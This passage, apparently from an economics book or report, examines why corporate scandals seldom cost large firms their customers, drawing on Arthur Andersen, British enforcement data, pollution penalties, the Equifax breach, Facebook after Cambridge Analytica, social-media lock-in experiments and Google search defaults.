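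Uber's size did not stop riders from leaving, yet most stayed. Even when customers can switch easily, they have to care enough about a firm's misconduct to do so. In *Why Big Firms Are Rarely Toppled by Scandals*, a short opinion piece about her research, Surdu argued that price, convenience and habit usually matter more to customers than a company's behavior. Size may add a little to convenience, since a service with more drivers can often pick people up sooner.

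Surdu also thought that scandals rarely do lasting damage unless a court finds the company liable. Arthur Andersen's history partly fits this. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after publishing false accounts. In March 2002 US prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice. By the end of the year it had stopped auditing public companies, and its clients had gone elsewhere.

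*Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?* (Barton 2005) reports that about 95 percent of the Andersen clients sampled changed auditors only after the firm's indictment, when Enron's collapse had been front-page news for months. Some clients may have waited because changing auditors while finishing the year's accounts is awkward. But the indictment also threatened to put Andersen out of business, and a company needs an auditor that will still exist next year. Much of the rush to leave may therefore have been a response to the prosecution rather than to the scandal. The clients that left soonest had more press coverage, more analysts following them and more institutional shareholders. Barton concluded that they cared more about their own reputation for credible accounts.

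A Japanese case comes closer to isolating the effect of reputation. In May 2006 regulators suspended ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of the accounting firm PwC, for two months over its role in an accounting fraud at the company Kanebo. Auditors in Japan faced almost no threat from lawsuits, so clients had little reason to worry that damages would ruin the firm. Skinner and Srinivasan report in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* that about a quarter of its clients left, and that larger and faster-growing clients were more likely to go. Some must have left because of the suspension itself. Even so, losing that many clients would be a heavy penalty for most firms, and ChuoAoyama lost them despite being one of the largest auditors in the country.

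Low customer turnover in years without a scandal is weak evidence of lock-in, because customers who seldom leave may simply be content. GAO's *Accounting Firm Consolidation* (2003), a survey by the audit office of the US Congress, found that half of 159 large companies had kept the same auditor for ten years or more. Apart from Andersen's former clients, few had switched in the past decade. Yet after the scandal, Andersen's clients all found new auditors within months.

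Andersen's clients could leave because four other firms were able to take them, and its size did not protect it once they decided to go. GAO reported in a companion study that only 13 percent of Andersen's public-company clients went to an auditor outside that group. The four also bought many of Andersen's offices, so some clients could keep familiar staff under a new name. In the condition for honesty, Andersen had a lot of future profit and a λ that turned out to be close to 1.

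The firms that took those clients are harder to punish. By 2003 the four audited 78 percent of US public companies, which made 99 percent of all public companies' sales, according to GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003). A large company unhappy with its auditor had at most three others to choose from, and often fewer, because an auditor must be independent of the company it audits. If one of the three was already selling the company consulting services that its auditor may not provide, the company had to give up those services or choose between the other two.

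GAO found no evidence that competition in the audit market had suffered by then, and a simple model suggested that four firms could still compete hard on price. But GAO thought a fifth large firm was unlikely to emerge. On average, the four had almost three times as many partners and more than five times as many other professional staff as the next three firms. Even simulated mergers among smaller firms did not produce a serious competitor for the largest clients. Prosecutors have since been wary of indicting any of the four, partly because another collapse like Andersen's would leave only three.

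## What happens when the people harmed were never the customers?

When a bank launders money for a drug gang, the gang's victims are usually not the bank's customers, so they have no accounts to close. Studies of share prices suggest that harming third parties does little or no damage to a firm's reputation, even when its customers could easily leave.

### What British fines did to share prices

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) compares misconduct against a firm's own customers and investors with misconduct against third parties, using announcements by Britain's financial regulators. Until about 2011, the regulators kept investigations secret while they were under way, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation on the same day. British shareholders also rarely sue, so investors learned nearly the whole legal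 cost at once. In the United States, such news usually comes out in pieces over several years, which makes lost reputation harder to separate from expected penalties.

They collected 341 enforcement actions from January 2001 through January 2011. They kept the 40 in which a listed company was involved, the full cost was known, and they found no leak or unrelated news that might have moved the share price. In 26 of these, the firm had harmed customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable mortgage investments. In the other 14, the victims were third parties. The table shows average results as a percentage of the firm's market value, with share prices measured against the market over the three days around the announcement.

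| | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | none detected |

On these averages, a firm worth £1 billion that mistreated its customers or investors lost about £26 million in value but owed only £3 million in fines and compensation. A firm of the same size that harmed third parties had no detectable loss in value, although its fine was larger.

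Armour and colleagues estimated that the reputational loss across all 40 cases averaged 1.41 percent of a firm's value, nearly nine times the average fine but only five times the fines and compensation together. Some of this loss might instead have been profit that a firm could no longer make from a banned practice. To check, they compared clearly profitable abuses, such as mis-selling, with lapses such as telling the stock market important news late, and found no reliable difference in the size of the loss.

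The evidence on third parties is thinner. Seven of the 14 cases were failures to report transactions, which may not have hurt anyone much. With so few cases, a true loss of 2 percent would also be hard to rule out. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and third-party cases still showed no loss when the researchers added back nearly all the listed-company cases they had dropped.

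Larger firms lost a smaller share of their value. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors already know more about large firms and so learn less from an announcement. Customers of a big bank may also find it harder to leave. The data fit both explanations, and the size effect disappeared in some checks.

### Polluters pay the law

Pollution usually harms neighbors rather than customers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) studied 478 American cases from 1980 to 2000 and measured how each firm's share price moved over the two days around the first press report. Firms lost value, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties and were larger where the penalties were larger. The paper concluded that most of the discipline on polluters comes from the law and little from reputation.

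*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of the study, reports that shares fell by an average of 1.69 percent when the first news was an allegation and 1.58 percent when it was a formal charge. In the 148 cases with penalty data, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million, and cleanup and compliance averaged $93.6 million, both in 2000 dollars. Together, these legal costs averaged 2.26 percent of a firm's market value, while its shares lost only 0.62 percent. The share losses may have been smaller because investors had allowed for some cleanup costs before the news came out, and a few huge bills at small firms may have pulled up the average cost.

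The press did not report some of these cases until the firm settled. With those cases excluded, legal costs accounted for about four-fifths of the loss in share value, and the remaining fifth was not statistically distinguishable from zero. By contrast, the researchers' earlier work attributed over 90 percent of the cost of committing fraud to lost reputation.

The study drew its sample from a single newspaper, which would have favored newsworthy cases. That should have made reputational penalties look larger than usual, so it does not explain why the study found so little. The data also predate social media and most sustainable investing, which might have made customers and investors less forgiving, but *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer cases and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.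 Share prices fell less than in the earlier study, and legal penalties were larger in dollars but smaller relative to the value of the firms.

A polluter with captive customers may pass even its legal costs on to them. Foroughi, Hamisheh Bahar and Ng (2024) studied US power companies after the Environmental Protection Agency found violations at their plants. The plants cut generation, burned less coal and installed pollution controls, partly with public subsidies. The companies' revenue and electricity prices went up. Prices may have risen partly for other reasons, but regulators often let utilities recover the cost of new equipment from customers. When they do, households pay for much of the reduction in pollution.

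### Why customers overlook harm to strangers

Jonathan Karpoff, who worked on both the pollution study and the accounting-fraud research described earlier, explained the contrast in a 2012 survey for *The Oxford Handbook of Corporate Reputation*. Counterparties change their terms with a firm when its misconduct makes them worry about their own dealings with it. A lender that learns a borrower has falsified its accounts has reason to doubt the figures on the borrower's loan application, but a driver who learns that an oil company has polluted a river has no reason to expect worse gasoline.

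The two kinds of harm overlap. A spill may make business customers suspect that a company is careless about everything, and some of its employees may live beside the polluted river. Disgust may also drive some customers away, as it seems to have done at the sued retailers in the phone-data study. If Karpoff is right, such reactions should be too weak or too rare to make much difference, which fits the pollution data.

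If so, competition does not solve the problem. Even if a polluter's customers are all free to leave, λ is close to zero because none of them has a reason to. Only the law can then deter the polluter, as with a firm whose customers cannot leave. A firm that could save $20 million by polluting, but would owe $107 million if caught (the average fine plus the average cleanup bill), would be deterred only if it thought the chance of having to pay was at least 19 percent.

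### The people in the files

Equifax is one of three large American credit bureaus, along with Experian and TransUnion. Banks and other lenders regularly send it records of who owes them money and who pays on time. It combines these into a file on each person and sells reports to lenders deciding whether to make a loan. Lenders are therefore both its suppliers and customers. Some individuals buy credit monitoring from Equifax, but most people in its files have never bought anything from it. They can't withdraw their data, and they could avoid Equifax only by avoiding most lenders.

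A lender isn't entirely free to leave either. Each bureau has some records that the others lack, so a lender that drops one risks missing an applicant's unpaid debts. At the time of the breach, lenders generally needed reports from all three bureaus to sell a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies at the center of the US mortgage market.

Between May and July 2017, hackers used a flaw in Equifax's website software to steal Social Security numbers, driver's license details and other data on about 147 million people. Equifax told the public in September, six weeks after it discovered the theft. Its shares lost a third of their value within a week. A year later, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the shares had regained almost 90 percent of that loss. Equifax said there had been no mass defection of clients, and its revenue for the second quarter of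 2018 was a record $877 million.

Equifax did tell investors, though, that some clients had postponed or canceled new projects until it could reassure them about security. Its revenue grew by 7 percent in 2017, to $3.36 billion, but by less than 2 percent in 2018. If growth had stayed at 7 percent, revenue in 2018 would have been about 5 percent higher. That probably overstates the damage, because mortgage lending was also weak that year. Even that estimate is smaller than the relative fall of 7 to 8 percent that von Meyerinck and colleagues found at companies sued by their shareholders.

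Growth later resumed. Equifax (2026) reported revenue of $6.07 billion for 2025, about 80 percent more than in 2017, although inflation and acquisitions account for part of the increase. In July 2026, it reported second-quarter revenue of $1.70 billion, nearly double the record figure of eight years earlier. Third-quarter revenue was $1.69 billion, which Equifax said was 10 percent higher than a year before.

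### What the victims received

In July 2019 Equifax settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 48 states and the lawyers behind more than 300 class-action suits. According to Nextgov's *Equifax announces $671 million settlement for 2017 hack*, the deal included a $380.5 million fund for victims, plus $125 million more if over seven million people signed up for credit monitoring. Victims could claim ten years of free monitoring and up to $20,000 for losses they could trace to the breach.

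An equal split of the fund would have given each person $2.59. Few people could prove a larger loss, because the stolen data had not turned up for sale. In 2020, US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. People who already had credit monitoring could ask for up to $125 in cash instead, but the settlement set aside $31 million for these payments, enough to pay only 248,000 people in full. So many applied that the Federal Trade Commission soon warned them to expect far less.

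When Senator Mark Warner welcomed the settlement, he said, "Americans don't choose to have companies like Equifax collecting their data." He wanted steep penalties for that reason. Congress held hearings and required credit bureaus to offer free credit freezes, but it made no major change to federal data protection law. A freeze stops new lenders from seeing a person's file, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in that person's name, but the bureau still holds the data.

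### Who made Equifax change?

Barrett (2023), in *A hack at Equifax exposed the data of 147 million people*, put Equifax's expenses from the breach at close to $3 billion, nearly a year's revenue at the time. He counted $1.4 billion of this as settlement payments. That figure appears to include $1 billion that Equifax agreed to spend on its own security, since this and the victims' fund add up to $1.38 billion. Equifax replaced its senior management and rebuilt its computer systems, and it now promotes the new systems to investors as a source of growth.

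The first changes at Equifax came before any penalty. The chief executive left within three weeks of the announcement, by which time the shares had plunged and Congress and the Federal Trade Commission had started asking questions. By September 2018, Equifax had hired new heads of security and technology and added more than $200 million to that year's security and technology budget. Eight state banking regulators had also obtained an order requiring stronger oversight. The $1 billion commitment came a year later, when much of the work was under way.

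The board faced all these pressures at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Shareholders could dismiss the directors, and clients wanted proof that their data would be safe, but both had reason to worry about lawsuits and regulators as well as lost business. Equifax's creditors reacted late, and mainly to the expense. In May 2019 the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Equifax's credit rating, citing the breach, the expected settlements and higher security costs.

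The share price gives a rough idea of how much Equifax lost through damage to its reputation, beyond its direct expenses. A year after the announcement, the shares were only 3 or 4 percent below their old price, but the US stock market had risen by about 16 percent. Equifax was therefore about 17 percent behind the market. For a company worth some $17 billion before the breach, that is nearly $3 billion, about as much as Barrett's figure for its expenses. The match is partly luck, since investors in 2018 could not have known the final bill and other news also affected the price. Still, it makes a large and lasting loss of business unlikely.

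The victims had almost no direct influence on Equifax, but officials and lawyers acting for them did. Even without that pressure, Equifax's clients would probably have insisted on better security, because a leak can embarrass the banks that supplied the data. They would have had less reason to insist on compensation for the victims.

Equifax is an imperfect test of Karpoff's explanation because its customers had almost as little choice about dealing with it as its victims did. For about three weeks in the spring of 2022, Equifax sent some incorrect credit scores to lenders, who are its customers. By its own count, just under 300,000 people's scores were off by 25 points or more, and its revenue still rose by 4 percent that year. Lenders may have judged the error too small to matter. But their limited choice of bureaus may have protected Equifax as much as the fact that the 2017 breach mostly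 harmed people who weren't its customers.

### Other data breaches

Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Corporate Reputations*, found that an unexpected breach typically cut a company's share price by 1 to 1.5 percent. Equifax's fall in the first week was more than 20 times as large. It had lost unusually sensitive records on an enormous number of people, and investors could expect a correspondingly large legal bill. Security is also part of what a credit bureau sells, whereas a theft of employee records at Coca-Cola, as Akey and colleagues point out, does not change the taste of the drink.

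The damage elsewhere was small but lasting. Surveys showed weaker brands after a breach, and companies' market value stayed lower relative to the book value of their assets for up to five years. Equifax's shares fit this pattern better than its revenue does. Barrett took their 34 percent rise from before the breach to August 2023 as a sign of recovery, but the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose by about three-quarters over the same period. Higher interest rates had hurt mortgage lending by then, so the breach explains at most part of the gap.

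Akey and colleagues also looked at how companies tried to repair their reputations. In the four years after a data breach, companies gave $700,000 to $1.49 million more to charity each year than similar companies without one. Their political action committees donated $100,000 to $250,000 more in the next election cycle, and companies with major government contracts increased these donations the most. Wages rose by $600 to $1,200 per employee, but only if the breach had exposed employees' records.

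The people in Equifax's files could not quit, as employees can, or take their business elsewhere, as a government can with its contracts. Equifax's first offer to them was less generous, and the ten years of free monitoring came only with the settlement. The website where they could check whether hackers had their data carried terms implying that anyone who used it gave up the right to sue. Equifax changed the wording after journalists noticed it.

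## Why did Facebook keep growing after Cambridge Analytica?

Unlike most of the people in Equifax's files, Facebook's users had all chosen to sign up, and any of them could delete their account in a few minutes. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that data on tens of millions of them had reached Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. An academic had collected the data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook's rules at the time let such apps collect data about their friends too. Facebook later said that up to 87 million people might have been affected. A campaign called #DeleteFacebook urged users to leave, and Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for two days. Cambridge Analytica closed in May, but Facebook kept growing.

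### Users, revenue and the share price

Facebook counted anyone who logged in on a given day as a daily user. The table uses Facebook's quarterly reports, which give the average number of daily users over the last month of each quarter.

| Daily users (millions) | US and Canada | Europe | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 184 | 277 | 1,401 |
| March 2018 | 185 | 282 | 1,449 |
| September 2018 | 185 | 278 | 1,495 |
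| December 2018 | 186 | 282 | 1,523 |
| December 2019 | 190 | 294 | 1,657 |

The number of daily users in the United States and Canada had fallen for the first time just before the scandal. Nextgov's *Despite #deleteFacebook, U.S. Users Are Logging In As Much As Ever* called the rebound in March "somewhat unexpected", though the news broke only halfway through that month. The number then stayed flat until the end of the year. Facebook lost four million daily users in Europe by September, which it blamed on a strict new EU privacy law that took effect in May. *Despite All Its Blunders, Facebook Continues to Attract New Users* (Abril, 2019) attributes most of the growth at the end of 2018 to India, Indonesia and the Philippines.

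Revenue rose by 37 percent in 2018, to $55.8 billion, and by 27 percent in 2019, to $70.7 billion.

Facebook's shares fared less well. They fell from $185 to $152 within two weeks of the news, recovered by mid-May and reached $217 in July. They then lost 19 percent in a day when Facebook warned of slower growth and higher costs, partly because of spending on security and new privacy choices for users. They ended 2018 at $131 and 2019 at $205. Measured from just before the news, their return was about 14 percentage points ahead of the S&P 500 in July 2018, 20 points behind in December, and 6 points behind a year later. Those swings are too large to give a reliable estimate of the reputational penalty.

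Facebook changed its name to Meta in 2021. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of the company's main apps (Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp) in the third quarter of 2026. Meta's revenue for those three months was $64.6 billion, more than its revenue for all of 2018.

### Fewer clicks from the same people

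In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans in late April 2018, reported by The National, a quarter of Facebook's users said they had deleted their accounts or were using it less, another quarter said they were using it more, and half said their habits had not changed. A few weeks later, the Pew Research Center found that 26 percent of adult American users had deleted the app from their phones at some point in the past year. Deleting the app leaves the account open, so a user can still log in from a computer or reinstall the app.

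Independent data also pointed to less activity. The analytics firm Mixpanel found that actions on Facebook such as likes, shares and posts had fallen by almost 20 percent since April 2018, with more than half of that drop coming within a month (Hern, 2019, *Facebook Usage Falling After Privacy Scandals, Data Suggests*).

These findings are consistent because a daily user is anyone who logs in, however briefly. Suppose that of 100 equally active users, one deletes her account, 24 halve their use, 25 use Facebook a fifth more and the rest carry on as before. Activity falls by 8 percent, but the number of users falls by only 1 percent, and a few sign-ups elsewhere can offset that loss.

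Revenue, however, grew mainly because Facebook earned more from the users it already had. Its quarterly revenue per user in the United States and Canada rose by 30 percent in a year, to about $35 in late 2018. Facebook earned about $3 a quarter from each user in Asia, so new users there could not have made up for the revenue from lost American users.

The scandal may not have caused the fall in activity. People were already moving from public posts to private messages, which a count of likes and posts would probably not include. By 2018, they sent 63 Facebook messages for every post, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's antitrust ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025).

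### The cost of leaving alone

Because of network effects, a person who quits Facebook on their own loses contact there with everyone who stays. If a group of 50 friends moved to another service together, they would lose little, but each may stay because the others do, even if all of them are angry with Facebook.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of lock-in on TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They recruited more than 1,000 American college students and asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A computer would make one student at each university a random offer, and the student would get the deal only if the offer was at least as high as their own figure. Students therefore had no reason to exaggerate. On average, they wanted $55 to give up TikTok alone and $47 to give up Instagram.

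The researchers then described a larger study that would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. Users wanted only $39 to quit TikTok and $37 to quit Instagram if the other participants were also asked to quit. The researchers then asked what users would pay, or want to be paid, for every participant, including themselves, to lose the platform at once. The average user would pay $24 to get rid of TikTok and $6 to get rid of Instagram.

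These answers let us calculate the value of being on or off each platform, compared with a campus where that platform doesn't exist.

| Average value to a user over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Using it while others use it | −$24 | −$6 |
| Being without it while others use it | −$79 | −$53 |
| Gain from staying | $55 | $47 |

The average TikTok user would be better off if the platform disappeared, but worst off if they were the only one without it. If a scandal made TikTok worth $30 less to them, they would still be $25 better off staying than quitting alone.

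*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that 60 percent of TikTok users would have paid to remove TikTok from campus, while 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid to remove Instagram. But when asked whether they would prefer a world without the platform, only 33 percent of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57 percent of Instagram users. With non-users included, the figures were 57 percent for TikTok and 58 percent for Instagram. Only 5 percent of students wanted a world without map apps, so they were not just hostile to technology. Among users who preferred a world without their platform, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for still using it.

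About half of the invited users refused to take part, and those who agreed were probably less attached to the platforms. Even among those who refused the Instagram study, 39 percent preferred a world without Instagram. Participants also doubted that the campus-wide study would happen, putting the chance at about 45 percent for Instagram.

The experiment did not cover Facebook. Bursztyn and colleagues note that users in earlier studies wanted similar payments to quit Facebook while others stayed, but those studies did not measure what users would pay for everyone to lose it. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that many unhappy users stayed on Facebook in 2018 because their friends did, but it does not show how many.

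### Did users mind?

Meta's own surveys suggest that Facebook's users cared about privacy, since the scandal caused the largest fall in their opinion of the company in its history. Better evidence came in 2021, when Apple made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most users refused, which took one tap and, unlike leaving Facebook, didn't cut them off from friends. Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue the next year as a result.

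Many people who disliked what Facebook had done may not have disliked it enough to change their habits. An internal Meta study cited by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found no consistent effect of users' opinions on how often they posted, commented or liked, or on advertising revenue. This is hard to explain by lock-in alone, because someone can keep an account for birthday messages and halve their time on it with little risk of losing touch with anyone.

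Users may also have felt that the scandal had little to do with them. About 70 million of those affected were American, a minority of Facebook's American users. None had money stolen, and Facebook had stopped apps from collecting friends' data in this way by 2015, so leaving in 2018 would not have undone the harm. Karpoff's explanation for why customers overlook pollution may therefore apply here, even though the victims were users. Advertisers, who provide nearly all of Facebook's revenue, had even less reason to worry, because detailed user data made its advertising valuable to them.

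Some of the users who left went to Instagram, which Facebook had bought in 2012. The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, later paid some of 6,000 volunteers $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. Those paid to avoid Facebook spent more of the freed time on Instagram than on any other app except YouTube. Instagram's share of that time was four times its earlier share of their phone use. If angry users behaved the same way in 2018, Facebook's owner kept some of the advertising revenue it would otherwise have lost. But List's volunteers were responding to money rather than a scandal, so their choices are only a rough guide.

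### Where else could users go?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook in 2020, accusing it of illegally keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. At trial, the FTC pointed out that users had become less happy with Meta but weren't using its apps any less, and argued that they had no alternative. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg rejected that argument and ruled that Meta was not a monopoly.

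He relied mainly on what people did when an app became unavailable or more costly to use. After India banned TikTok in 2020, time spent on Facebook there rose by more than 60 percent in nine months, while a weighted average of similar countries showed no change. When TikTok went offline in the United States for half a day in January 2025, Americans spent 58 to 72 percent more time on Instagram, depending on the measure. When Meta's own apps failed for several hours in 2021, users turned mostly to TikTok and YouTube. If the market included both, Meta's share of the time Americans spent in it was about 30 percent. Without YouTube, its share was 54 percent.

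This is the strongest evidence that Meta's users have alternatives, but it mostly concerns a later period. The ruling covered the market as it stood in 2025, and Boasberg accepted that Facebook and similar apps may have formed a separate market when the FTC sued. TikTok did not arrive in the United States until 2018. The only experiment from that year was a 90-minute YouTube outage, when people spent 7 percent more time on Facebook. By 2025, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends and most of it watching videos, which a rival can supply without knowing who their friends are. So lock-in was probably stronger in 2018. The FTC has appealed, and MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the agency was still pressing its case in October.

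The ruling is compatible with the student experiment because the two concern different decisions. Boasberg asked whether people would spend less time on Meta's apps if the apps got worse, while the students said what it would take for them to give up an app completely. A user can move an hour a day to TikTok and keep a Facebook account for messages and invitations. Meta estimated in 2021 that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok spent 17 to 26 percent less time on Facebook as a result. Users could evidently cut back when a rival offered something they liked better, so lock-in probably explains why few deleted their accounts after Cambridge Analytica better than it explains why they kept scrolling. They more likely kept scrolling because their anger was weak or short-lived.

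### Regulators and advertisers

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion for breaking a 2012 privacy order. It was by far the largest privacy penalty any company had faced, and equaled about a month of Facebook's revenue. Facebook's shares rose nearly 2 percent on the day newspapers reported the amount, because investors had expected a fine of about that size since April. If regulators catch half of such breaches, a $5 billion fine would deter only breaches that earn less than $2.5 billion, or little more than two weeks of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

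The settlement also required a privacy committee of independent directors and regular personal certifications from Zuckerberg. These terms may have mattered more than the money, since a false certification could expose him to prosecution. Seven years later, Meta and the FTC were still arguing over who enforces the settlement. In Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, a lawyer for Meta maintains that only the court can.

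In July 2020, more than 1,000 advertisers, including Unilever and Coca-Cola, paused their spending on Facebook in a boycott organized by civil rights groups over hate speech. Unlike users, they were paying customers and did not need their friends to leave with them. Facebook's shares fell by 8 percent on the day Unilever joined, but recovered within weeks. Revenue from July to September was 22 percent higher than a year before.

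Facebook had more than eight million advertisers, and the largest 100 provided only 16 percent of its revenue. It also sold advertising space by auction, which limited its losses when advertisers joined the boycott. If a bidder willing to pay $10 drops out and the next is willing to pay $9, the seller loses about $1. The boycott still won some concessions, including labels on politicians' posts that broke its rules and an outside audit of how Facebook handled hate speech. Most of the boycotters came back. Some may have given up little by pausing, since the pandemic had already led many companies to cut their advertising.

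State governments have since cost Meta far more than its users or advertisers did. In August 2026, the company agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, and promised to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) reported that its operating income for that quarter fell 37 percent, to $13.0 billion. Without the $9.9 billion charge for the settlement, it would have risen about 11 percent.

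## Do online platforms get worse once their users are locked in?

The writer and activist Cory Doctorow coined the term "enshittification" in 2022 for a decline that he thinks most online platforms go through. He regards Facebook as the clearest example. The term applies to companies that connect two groups, such as shoppers with sellers or users with advertisers. In *Tiktok's enshittification*, a January 2023 essay on his blog Pluralistic, he argued that a platform first treats its users well, then exploits them to benefit its business customers, and finally exploits the business customers too, keeping the gains for its shareholders. After that, he wrote, platforms "die". Doctorow (2025) expanded the argument into a book, *Enshittification*, with case studies of Facebook, Amazon, the iPhone and Twitter.

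### From good deals to bad ones

Amazon spent years selling and shipping goods below cost. Its customers prepaid for a year's shipping through Prime and bought e-books they would lose if they left. Most stopped looking anywhere else, so sellers had to be on Amazon, which at first charged them low commissions. By 2023, according to Doctorow's Pluralistic essay, sellers were paying more than 45 percent of the sale price in fees, though some of that covers storage and delivery. They also had to bid against one another to appear near the top of search results. When Doctorow searched for "cat beds", the whole first screen was ads.

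In an interview with Democracy Now! (2025), Doctorow said that Facebook had attracted people in 2006 by promising to show them only what they had asked to see and, unlike its rival MySpace, never to spy on them. Once their friends had joined, Facebook filled their feeds with ads and publishers' articles. Publishers came to depend on those readers, and Facebook then charged them to reach their own subscribers.

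In Doctorow's account, managers make their service worse on purpose, whereas the managers of Hirschman's lazy monopoly let it slide because they want a quiet life. Companies have always had a reason to make their service worse, so Doctorow's explanation depends on what used to stop them. He names four restraints, including competition and regulation, and thinks all of them have weakened. Doctorow (2024), in *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story*, blames the loss of competition on lax antitrust enforcement, which let big companies buy their rivals. Regulation then weakened too, because a few large companies can lobby together more easily than hundreds of small ones.

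Another restraint was users' ability to modify a product. People can install an ad blocker for websites, but laws against breaking digital locks make it risky to offer one for a phone app. Skilled workers could also refuse to build things they were ashamed of, as long as other employers wanted to hire them. According to Washington Monthly (2025), technology companies laid off a quarter of a million people in 2023 despite record profits.

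### A bargain followed by a rip-off

Economists had studied much of this pattern long before Doctorow named it. In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer survey, firms sell cheaply to win customers and then charge them as much as they can without driving them away. Suppose two firms sell the same software, which costs $50 a year to supply, and a customer who switches loses $30 worth of time and data. In the second year, the rival can't charge less than $50 without losing money, so switching would cost the customer at least $80. The current supplier can therefore charge almost $80. In the first year, both firms know that each customer they win will bring $30 of extra profit later, so they bid the price down to $20. Ignoring interest, the customer pays $100 over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

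Customers get this deal even if they don't foresee the second-year price, because firms compete just as hard for naive customers as for careful ones. But a firm with no rival in the first year doesn't need to offer the discount. If it charges $50 that year and $80 the next, the customer pays $130 in total.

If a free platform paid people to join, many would take the money and never come back. The platform can offer extra features instead, but a feature that costs $30 to provide may be worth only $10 to users.

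Early competition also fails to compensate customers fully when the later harm to them exceeds the firm's gain. Suppose a platform can earn $12 a year from each user by showing misleading ads that cost the user $28. Users with a switching cost of $30 will stay. Firms competing for those users in the first year will offer them at most the $12 they expect to gain, leaving the users at least $16 worse off. When a product has network effects, the users harmed later may not be the ones who received the early offers, because some join after the rivals have gone. Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for users who will later be locked in can be fierce enough to replace ordinary competition, but they think incompatible products more often protect the dominant firm.

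A real platform has old and new users at the same time and often has to treat them alike. Klemperer (2005) explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that such a firm must choose between exploiting its existing customers and attracting new ones. Suppose extra ads would earn $10 from each of 100 existing users but put off all newcomers, who are worth $30 each. With 50 potential newcomers, the platform would gain $1,000 from the ads but lose $1,500. With only 20, it would lose $600, so it would show the ads. A platform may therefore get worse simply because fewer new users are left to recruit.

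### How much worse could Google get?

Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches, although users can change search engines in a few clicks and don't need their friends to switch too. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly through contracts that made it the default search engine on browsers and phones. His opinion described a 2020 study in which Google estimated that it would not lose much revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. The study is evidence that Google could let quality fall, but it does not show that Google did so.

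Mehta had firmer evidence about advertisers, Google's business customers. He found that Google had profitably raised the price of text ads well above the competitive level, given advertisers less information about the searches that triggered their ads, and stopped letting them opt out of having their keywords matched to similar searches. The Justice Department later quoted these findings in *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of courtroom slides.

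In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied why people stay with Google through an experiment that 1,461 American desktop users completed. They asked one group of Google users to choose a default search engine and walked them through the settings. Only 1.2 percent chose Microsoft's Bing. They offered others money to use Bing for two weeks. Bing's share of searches rose to 31 percent among people offered $1, 64 percent among those offered $10 and 74 percent among those offered $25. Evidently, many people only weakly preferred Google, while some strongly preferred it.

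After the two weeks, the researchers asked the paid users to choose again, and 33 percent of those who had switched kept Bing. Two-thirds of the people who kept it and answered a later survey said it was better than they had expected. Another group received $10 to change their default for two days, with no reminder to change it back. Four weeks later, Bing still had 40 percent of that group's searches. Of those still using Bing, 42 percent said it was because they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38 percent said it was because they preferred it.

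Allcott and colleagues estimated that switching costs were negligible but that 34 percent of users never paid attention to the choice of search engine. If all the other users left Google, λ would be 0.66, and it could go higher only if a scandal made inattentive users take notice. Google's users are locked in differently from Facebook's. Most of them think Google is the better product, and the default setting keeps them from testing that belief.

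The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the paid users by secretly reversing the order of the ordinary results on each page. These users rated Bing's quality lower. Bing's market share fell by 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the true fall could have been as large as 9 points. A fall that large would matter, since only a third of the people who switched stayed with Bing afterward. But the share of searches in which people clicked an ad roughly doubled, from 1.7 to 3.6 percent. A search engine that earns money from ads may therefore profit from worse results as long as its users stay.

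### Has search quality fallen?

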